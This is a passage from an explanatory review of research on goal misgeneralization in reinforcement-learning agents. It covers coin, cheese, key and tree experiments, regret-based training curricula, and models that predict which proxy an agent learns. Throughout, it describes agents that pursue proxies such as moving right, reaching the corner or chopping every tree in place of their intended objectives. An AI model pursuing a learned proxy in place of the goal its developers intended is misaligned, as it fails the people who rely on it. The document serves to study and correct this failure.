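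In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with adding diversity is that a developer would have to anticipate every relevant feature before deployment. They suggest this is hard even in image classification, where classifiers have relied on snow to recognize wolves and on rulers in the picture to recognize malignant skin lesions.

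### Shifts that the agent causes itself

Deploying an agent only in the environment it trained in may not be enough to prevent proxy pursuit, as two of Shah and colleagues' grid games show.

Monster Gridworld is played on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. A shielded agent destroys any monster that runs into it but loses the shield. Each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, which makes monsters faster than the agent on average, so shields are valuable as long as monsters remain.

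The agents that kept collecting useless shields had trained on 25-step episodes and had hardly ever been in a world without monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had time to destroy all the monsters and keep playing without them. In 200-step tests, they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields only about as often as a random agent would. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

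More training on short episodes would probably not have helped, because every agent had trained for at least 3 billion steps and its performance had levelled off by then. The short episodes did contain information about the reward, since apples always earned a point and shields never did, but they had no stretches in which preferring shields would have reduced the agent's reward.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops, on a grid that holds at most ten. It learns continuously, with no episodes and no separate test. If n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

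r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

With nine trees standing, a new one appears about every 3.5 steps on average. With one tree left, it takes about 11.5 steps, and with none left it takes a million. The agent should therefore slow down when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so the grid stays nearly full and chopping faster always brings more reward. As the agent improves, it clears the grid completely in most of the 256 parallel copies of the game. It then gets almost no reward for a long period before it learns to spare the last few trees. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

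Shah and colleagues read this as proxy pursuit, with "chop as fast as possible" as the proxy for "chop sustainably". I find this case less clear than the coin, because an agent that hadn't yet learned what happens when the trees run out would behave the same way. The game itself didn't change, and the shift occurred only because the agent became good enough at chopping to empty the grid. Testing the agent earlier, while it was still weak, would therefore have shown nothing wrong.

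### Why rare exceptions may not correct the agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a theory of how rare distinguishing levels can be before training stops correcting proxy pursuit. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective, so training there can never discourage the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended objective by more than a fixed amount C.

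Suppose that distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of training and that pursuing the proxy loses 1 unit of return in each. The average loss over all training levels is

0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

Real training stops before it reaches a perfect policy. If we model this by letting the learner accept any policy within 0.01 of the best average return, the proxy-pursuing policy is well within that margin. If the agent then moves to a setting where every level distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, it loses the full unit of return on each level.

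The first theorem generalizes this example. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment, and ε is the learner's tolerance.

**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, some policy achieves an average return in training within ε of the best possible, but in deployment pursues the proxy optimally and falls more than βC short of the best possible return.

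The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there. The goal of training is then to find the policy with the smallest regret on its own worst mixture of levels, rather than to average over a fixed mixture. In the example, the worst mixture for the proxy-pursuing policy consists entirely of distinguishing levels, so that policy's regret is 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

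**Theorem 2.** If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its return in deployment is at most ε below the best possible, for any mixture of the available levels.

The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

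The theorems differ in strength. The first shows that a bad policy can keep its average loss within the tolerance, but not that training will find such a policy. A large α doesn't guarantee safety either, because the average loss also depends on the loss from pursuing the proxy in each distinguishing level. If that loss were 0.1 instead of 1, distinguishing levels would have to make up more than 10% of training before the average loss exceeded a tolerance of 0.01.

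The second theorem covers every policy that meets its condition, but it assumes that the reward is correct even in rare situations the designers may not have thought about. It also assumes that the search for the worst mixture can produce distinguishing levels and finds the true worst case, although the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the search misses that worst case. If the agent can't see everything about its level, as with the hidden order of the spheres in MEDAL-ADR's task, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

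### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in the corner maze, in Keys and Chests, and in a maze that contains a piece of cheese and a dish. In most training levels of the third game, the cheese lies on the dish. In distinguishing levels, the two are apart, and reaching either one ends the episode. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

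Ordinary training, which draws new levels from a fixed mixture, produced proxy pursuit in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests when fewer than about 10% of levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the dish maze, the threshold was about 1%. These thresholds depend on the setup, including how prominently the dish appears in the network's input.

The average loss therefore can't be the whole explanation. When the object was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always went to the corner would lose roughly 1% of its return, and ordinary training did not correct it. When 2% of coins were moved in CoinRun, the loss was similar or smaller, yet ordinary training corrected the agent. It presumably also matters how easily each network can learn to go to the object.

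Longer training helped slightly, as expected if it lowers the tolerance. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing proxy pursuit as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Those methods add a second program that chooses the training levels. In the simpler version, a form of prioritized level replay, the program samples levels from the mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels accumulate in the store even if they are rare in the mixture. ACCEL, a more flexible version, also makes small random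 edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of a distinguishing level only if one was already in the store.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented proxy pursuit when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. Ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was the best combination and did well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

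Even so, the regret-based methods didn't produce perfect agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained mouse for each setting and moved the cheese through 122 positions in the same maze. Some mice still failed to get the cheese at certain positions. The methods also took about twice as long to run, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese mazes, because they play extra levels to estimate regret. The extra time is modest, and the 1.5-billion-step runs suggest that ordinary training could not have used it to close the gap in the dish maze.

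### Where the method failed

Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in every level. In the cheese mazes, that means finding the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to check 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects for each level. Computing the best possible return is infeasible in more complex environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that practical methods use heuristic substitutes because exact regret would require the optimal policy.

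Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an estimate of regret that replaces the best possible return with the best return the agent has achieved in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely score well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate is too low in the levels where it matters most. Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9, the agent usually gets 1.0 because it wastes time on keys, and its record is 1.1. Its true regret is 1.9, but the estimate is 0.1. An ordinary level where the agent's scores happen to vary by half a point would get a higher estimate, so ACCEL would keep that level instead and generate more like it.

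This weakness matters because an agent that consistently pursues a proxy will seldom happen to score highly on the intended objective. The method can therefore underestimate regret most severely for the agents that most need correcting. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a different criterion, learnability, which favors levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for proxy pursuit. Learnability could have a similar weakness, since a mouse that always goes to the corner may never solve a level where the cheese is elsewhere, and the criterion would then not select that level.

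When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods could not find any. ACCEL overcame this problem once Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed its edits to move the cheese. With such edits, designers don't need to know that the corner is a proxy, but they do need to build a level editor that can move the cheese. This is easy in a simulated maze but would be much harder for a feature that nobody thought of as variable.

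Training on the levels where the agent scores worst doesn't work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried this, and the store of training levels soon filled with ones in which nobody could score. In the corner maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents learned little and did badly even on ordinary levels, so a method meant to prevent proxy pursuit caused breakdown instead. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of zero.

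### Finding both objectives in the data

The methods so far need a correct reward in distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent received no rewards there.

ACE first trained on ordinary CoinRun. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by running right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical picture of each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

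A version without the human choice pursued the average of the two candidates and got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 71.70% for the full version. About half of the improvement came without human feedback.

If the result is sound, the training rewards and some unlabelled recordings were enough to suggest both objectives, even though ordinary training on the same rewards had taught the agent the wrong one. A developer could then detect and resolve the ambiguity with little effort. But ACE saw moved coins before its test, which the standard agent never did, and the extra practice on such levels may account for part of its gain. Because the algorithm is secret, outsiders also can't tell why it proposed the coin as the second candidate instead of one of the many other things that accompany reward in CoinRun, such as the wall behind the coin.

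### Training in stages

All of these agents trained towards a single intended objective, but developers often train a system in several stages with different aims. Brown and Young give the example of today's language models, which go through pre-training, fine-tuning on examples and then one or more kinds of RL. To study the effect of multi-stage training in a simple setting, they trained some of their maze agents to reach one object, and others to reach one object in a first stage and a different object in a second. An agent trained in two stages may have learned the new goal perfectly in its training mazes but still retain traces of the old one that would show only in mazes unlike those it trained in.

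## Which proxy does an agent learn, and can it be predicted?

Moving the coin and the cheese made agents choose between an object and a place, but an agent may also have to choose between two visible features. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Both objects were placed at random, so the mouse was usually following color rather than shape or position.

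### What the mouse could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran this experiment and found that the line or the gem was sometimes missing from the images the network received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the network receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares across, each square ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

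This changes how to interpret the 89%. Suppose the two objects vanish independently and a mouse that sees only one of them goes to it. Both are visible in 40% of runs, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. If the mouse reaches each object equally often when it sees neither, it would reach the gem in 45% of runs even if it always preferred the line, and in 85% if it always preferred the gem. The 89% result still favors color, but the test was much less able to reveal a preference for shape than it seemed.

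Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, always 5 by 5, with no dead ends and with objects that stay visible after the image is shrunk. Training took 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. A mouse heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference. Most of their first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility doesn't explain the original result.

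When they replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents preferred the line. The network receives color as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this to the network:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line | nothing |
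| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and training rewards both equally. An agent that uses the green grid should choose a green line over the gem, because the line looks exactly like its training goal. An agent that uses the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem. An observer would conclude that one agent pursues shape and the other pursues color, but they differ only in which grid they use.

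The agents' choices mostly fit this explanation. On black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. How strongly an agent favored green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The random seed alone could change the outcome. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

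Agents trained on a red line fit this pattern less well. A red line on black appears in only one grid, and a yellow line looks identical in that grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly, which the researchers could not explain. Perhaps the unfamiliar signal in the green grid led some agents to avoid the yellow line.

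### Testing 298 agents on 276 pairs

Brown and Young asked whether one could predict an agent's choices from its training history. They used 8-by-8 mazes in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, with a limit of 200 steps. The 12 possible goals combined one of three colors (red, blue or black) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring).

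They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals, giving 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue as a second-stage color because it would have mirrored red. They trained the other 190 of the 298 agents in one or two stages with a distractor in the maze, an object that had no effect on the reward.

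The 24 test objects also included a fourth color (green) and two more shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents.

### Do the choices fit a ranking?

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent might choose a red ring over a blue cross, the blue cross over a black plus, and the black plus over the red ring. To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

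P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A in σ(1), or 73%, of the episodes in which it reaches one of them. If B also scores 1 more than C, then A scores 2 more than C, and the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, but A over C only half the time.

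Brown and Young hid a quarter of each agent's pairs, fitted scores to the rest with the Elo method used to rate chess players, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each hidden pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers 297 agents, including those trained with distractors, and excludes near-ties. Each object still appeared in about 17 of the pairs used for fitting, so there was plenty of evidence for scoring both objects in a hidden pair.

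The agents' choices are therefore fairly consistent. This alone doesn't show that the agents have goals, because a fixed attraction to certain colors and shapes would also produce a consistent ranking.

The scores also cover episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young set the score for that outcome to zero, and the average object scored below zero. Agents typically didn't pursue most objects, although agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more of them. An agent that runs out of time may have broken down, or neither object may have attracted it, and the records don't show which.

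### Shape usually mattered more than color

Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given color or shape to see which features influenced its choices. Shape generally mattered more than color. The cross had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black.

However, the pattern depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favored crosses over red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly favored red objects and only weakly favored diamonds.

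This is the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of a convolutional network, and cite two earlier studies, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). But the agents that chose the gem also had convolutional networks, so the network type can't be the whole explanation.

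*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) also gives evidence against a fixed preference. An RL agent in a simulated 3D room received a one-word instruction and had to bump into whichever of two objects matched it. In training, the made-up word "dax" always referred to a black pencil. The test then offered, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork, to see whether the agent had linked the word to shape or color. Agents that had also learned eight color words and eight shape words chose by color. Agents showed a notable preference for shape only after training on 20 shape words and no color words. Hill and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the convolutional design.

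Image resolution is a more likely cause of the difference between the mazes than the balance of the training data. In both cases, each agent trained on one goal at a time, with a single color and a single shape. But Brown and Young drew every square at 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring, whereas the objects in the largest of the original mazes were one to four colored pixels. Resolution can't be the only cause, because agents in the 5-by-5 maze could see the shapes and most still chose the gem.

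The choice of objects probably also matters. Switching from a cross to a diamond reversed which feature dominated, and a thin diagonal line may be as weak a shape as the diamond. A red line also has only half of the color signal that a yellow gem has. Brown and Young also used a small network with three convolutional layers, while the gem experiments used the larger IMPALA design. Training one network on both sets of objects would help separate these causes.

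### Old goals persist and can block new ones

Brown and Young found that when agents were trained in two stages, features of the first goal kept much of their influence after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was still strongly drawn to blue objects and to diamonds, as well as to crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise matching agents that had never trained on it.

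If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's attraction to that feature grew stronger and its attraction to the new one stayed weak. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent was drawn to crosses far less than one that had trained only on the red cross. This makes sense because an agent already drawn to red will reach the red cross from the start of the second stage, so it has little left to learn. In some runs with a shared feature, the reward didn't dip when the goal changed.

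The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

To predict these choices, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, the latent values, and simulates how training would change them. The simulation has four steps.

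1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".

2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten latent values, and S is a grid of numbers that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.

3. Turn values into choices. The probability of reaching object a when object b is also present is

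   p(a) = e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

   where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

4. Simulate each training stage by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

   J = p + τ h(p), with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

   Here p is the probability of reaching the training goal. A second stage starts from the values that the first one left behind.

Without the entropy term h(p), the goal's value would go on rising for as long as the simulation ran. When there is no distractor, p = σ(v), and the slope of J is

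dJ/dv = (1 − τv) p(1 − p),

which reaches zero at v = 1/τ. Training therefore raises the value of the goal to 1/τ and then stops. Brown and Young's best fit was τ = 0.698, so a goal's value settles at about 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches a lone goal about 81% of the time.

A simplified example shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose the agent learns every feature at the same speed, training on one feature doesn't affect the others, all values start at zero, and τ is 0.5, so training stops when the goal's value is 2.

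| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent trained on the red diamond starts its second stage with a value of 1 for red, so the value of the red cross has to rise by only 1. Red and cross share that increase equally, which leaves the cross with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would more often choose the diamond, even though its most recent training was on a cross.

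Brown and Young point out that the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning predicts the same kind of blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

In the fitted model, each feature has a strength, which measures how quickly it gains value. The cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Together with the smaller effects between features, these strengths give a rough estimate of how a new agent would divide its goal's value. An agent trained on a red cross would place about two thirds of the value on the cross, and one trained on a red diamond would place about 56% on red. These estimates match the two agents whose preferences went in opposite directions.

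### How good are the predictions?

The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents: the 55 entries of S, plus τ and the starting value of w. Brown and Young tuned these to reduce the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also tuned simpler versions that either ignored the order of the stages or used only the last stage.

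| Mismatch (lower is better) | All agents | Agents left out of the tuning | Tuned on one stage, tested on two | Tuned without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

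The full model does almost as well on agents left out of the tuning as on those included, so its accuracy isn't just the result of overfitting. Any model that adds a value for color to a value for shape would have a mismatch of at least 0.125, even if tuned separately to each agent's choices. The full model therefore achieves about 89% of the improvement that a model of this kind can make over predicting equal chances.

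Predicting two-stage agents after tuning only on one-stage agents is a harder test, because the tuning data include no second stage. The mismatch rises to 0.185, still about half of what equal chances would give. The version that uses only the last stage does much worse in this and every other test, so the first stage clearly matters. The order of the stages matters much less, although it has clear effects when goals share a feature.

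Brown and Young also report that the model picks the right object in 87.71% of pairs that aren't near-ties if timeouts count as an outcome, and in 79.03% if only episodes in which the agent reached an object count. The lower figure probably includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, where a few episodes can decide which one counts as preferred. Using only the last stage gives 77.28% and 71.69%, so knowing an agent's full history adds about 7 to 10 percentage points.

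The accuracy depends on having already observed many similar agents. Every test reuses the same colors and shapes, and the model estimates how strongly a cross or a ring attracts agents from their recorded choices, so it would have no basis for predicting the pull of a new shape, such as a star. The model also needs someone to list the relevant features in advance. In these mazes the list is complete because Brown and Young designed the objects, but someone who described CoinRun by its coins, enemies and obstacles could leave out the direction of travel, which turned out to be the proxy.

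Brown and Young also acknowledge that they used only one algorithm, one network and one kind of game, with at most two stages and one training run per training history. The model also assumes that an object's value is its color's value plus its shape's value, which would fail for an agent drawn to red crosses but not to other red objects or other crosses. A version that allowed for such combinations did slightly worse, perhaps because it had to leave out the effects between features to limit the number of parameters.

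### Do agents learn the simplest proxy?

The two advantages that Langosco and colleagues suggested, simplicity and frequent encounters, might let one predict a proxy without first testing hundreds of agents.

The best direct test of simplicity comes from image classifiers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on pictures in which color, shape, size and orientation all pointed to the same answer, then tested them on pictures in which these cues disagreed. Three very different kinds of network relied on color by far the most, and repeating the training ten times with different starting weights hardly changed this. When color was removed from the set of cues, the networks relied mainly on size.

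Scimeca and colleagues explain this by each cue's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description. Far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find the simple rule. Their estimates of the cues' complexity matched the order in which networks preferred them.

This fits the yellow gem and the word-learning agents, but the agents in Brown and Young's mazes did not usually choose by color. A cross may also be simple for a convolutional network to detect, but unless someone measures that simplicity before the test, the explanation can fit any result. The strengths in Brown and Young's model can't serve as the measure, because they come from the same choices that simplicity is supposed to explain.

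Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, propose a measure for RL policies, the local learning coefficient λ. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform about equally well, and a low λ counts as simple. They prove that an idealized learner, after n episodes, favors the policy with the lowest value of approximately

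F = nG + λ ln n,

where G is the policy's average regret.

Suppose a proxy-pursuing policy has a λ 30 lower than the intended policy's but loses 0.1 more reward per episode. The idealized learner favors the proxy until n / ln n reaches 30 / 0.1 = 300, at about 2,300 episodes. If the proxy loses only 0.01 more per episode, because it rarely leads the agent to act wrongly in training, the learner switches at about 31,000 episodes. If the proxy loses no extra reward, as when the cheese is always in the corner, the learner keeps favoring the simpler policy however long training lasts.

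Elliott and colleagues tested the idea in a grid without inner walls, where the cheese was in the top left corner more often than anywhere else. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it moved towards the corner by a route through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated λ rose. So the mouse did pursue a simple proxy before it learned the intended objective.

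However, the theory's link to ordinary training is unproven, and the estimates of λ describe policies that training had already found. In every run, the estimate also fell gradually during the final phase while the mouse's behavior barely changed, so λ depends on how the network carries out a policy as well as on what the policy does. To predict a proxy, one would have to estimate λ for several candidate policies before training, then check whether the agent learned the one with the lowest value.

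### Or the one they meet most often?

An agent that reaches a red cross encounters the color and the shape at the same moment, so how often it encounters each proxy can't explain which one it learns.

The main evidence for this explanation is the agent that collected too many keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because agents pick up keys more often than they open chests. In their training mazes, though, keys were scarce, so a skilled agent that used every key would open one chest for each key it collected. Only an agent still learning would collect keys more often than it opened chests, because it could pick up a key without going on to open a chest. Any effect of this difference would therefore have to arise early in training and persist, as the first-stage goals did in Brown and Young's mazes.

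Keys were also necessary for earning reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much their frequency contributed. CoinRun doesn't separate the explanations either, because moving right is a simple rule that the agent also follows throughout the level, whereas it meets the coin only once. A better test would pair a simple proxy that the agent rarely encounters with a more complex one that it encounters often, and give both the same connection to the reward.

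## Does proxy pursuit reflect a goal or a reflex?

We can sometimes predict which proxy an agent will reach without knowing why it goes there. A mouse that runs to the corner might have a goal, choosing its actions because they lead to the corner. It could also be acting on reflex, having learned responses to what it sees that happen to end in the corner. A consistent ranking like the one Brown and Young found fits either explanation, and so does a high score on the formal measures of goal-directedness.

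Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define the goal reading in a demanding way. On their definition, a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. For a single action, this amounts to

a = argmax over a′ of U(T(s, a′)),

where T(s, a′) is the result that the network predicts for action a′ in situation s, and U is how strongly it favors that result. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned model for predicting what happens next and another for predicting reward. It generates many sequences of actions, scores where each would lead, and refines its plan accordingly. A reflex skips the prediction and the scoring:

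a = f(cue).

A frozen network without memory maps an image to an action, so at the level of inputs and outputs, everything it does looks like a reflex. The goal and reflex explanations differ on what happens between the image and the action, so they lead to different predictions about behavior.

| Test | If the agent has a goal | If the agent has a reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Block the direct route | It takes a longer way round, at a cost | It keeps giving its usual response |
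| Move the agent partway through | It sets off again for the same outcome | It responds to whatever it now sees |
| Change the target inside the network | It uses the same skills to go somewhere else | It has no separate target to change |
| Show the cue where responding is useless | It ignores the cue | It responds anyway |

The agent that collected too many keys failed the last test when it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys already in its inventory. The best evidence for CoinRun involves a wall.

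### Running through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent that ran past the coin was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time. If those runs were independent, its true rate of stopping there is unlikely to exceed about 3%.

They also studied the critic, the output that estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they mapped which parts of an image most affected the estimate, the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

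In a typical run with a passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The agent then kept moving right, into places the critic rated lower.

The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, and call the actor's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The two outputs' different tasks may be enough to explain the difference. The critic had to predict reward, and the wall was a large, reliable sign that reward was near. The actor had to pick an action, and moving right was nearly always correct. It never had to learn where to stop, because touching the coin ended the episode.

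If the actor had been trying to reach the places the critic rated highest, it would have stayed at the wall or turned back. So the critic, the part of this agent that most resembles an evaluation of outcomes, doesn't control what the frozen agent does. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would wrongly conclude that the agent seeks walls. The opposite mistake is also possible because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

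"Move right" fits a reflex well. It is a direction with no endpoint, and following it doesn't require the agent to predict where it will end up. The agent could also jump over lava and dodge enemies by responding only to what is just in front of it. Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, continuing the same response even though this could no longer achieve anything. The script that always moves right would also run through a passable wall.

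However, a goal of getting as far right as possible would explain the 114 runs equally well. The wall test rules out the end of the level as the agent's destination, but it can't distinguish a goal of getting further right from a reflex to move right. Distinguishing them would require a level where the agent has to go left before it can get further right, perhaps around a tall barrier. An agent with the goal would turn back, while an agent with only the reflex would push against the barrier.

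### A mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner

Reaching the corner of a maze often requires detours away from it, so the corner-seeking mouse can't be following a simple directional reflex. It could still be following a more complicated reflex that takes the walls into account.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese was at a random spot within the top right 5-by-5 region of each maze.

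They ran the mouse in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that forced a choice. In these mazes, the cheese lay outside the training region, and there was a "decision square" where the route to the cheese split off from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The remaining 28.6% were not all trips to the corner, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither place. (Mice that had trained with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 region at all.)

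To see whether the choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with three features:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes it had not seen. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removes a bit more than a third of the errors. The farther away the cheese was by any of these measures, the less likely the mouse was to go to it.

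The third distance, the straight-line distance to the cheese, matters most for telling a goal from a reflex. If the mouse weighed two goals against each other, the length of each route could affect its choice, but the straight-line distance should not, because the mouse can't walk through walls. A mouse drawn to whatever looks close would respond to the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues report that this distance predicts the mouse's choice even after they account for the number of steps, and conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

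The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Its printed coefficient also changes sign, from −0.516 when the regression includes the other two features listed above to +0.523 when it includes all six of the distances Mini and colleagues found useful, although they describe the direction of the effect as stable. Either one of these coefficients is a misprint or the effect depends on what else is in the regression. They also repeated the analysis on 13 mice that had trained with regions of different sizes. The straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected negative effect in nine, no effect in three and a positive effect in one. The other two features had negative effects in all 13.

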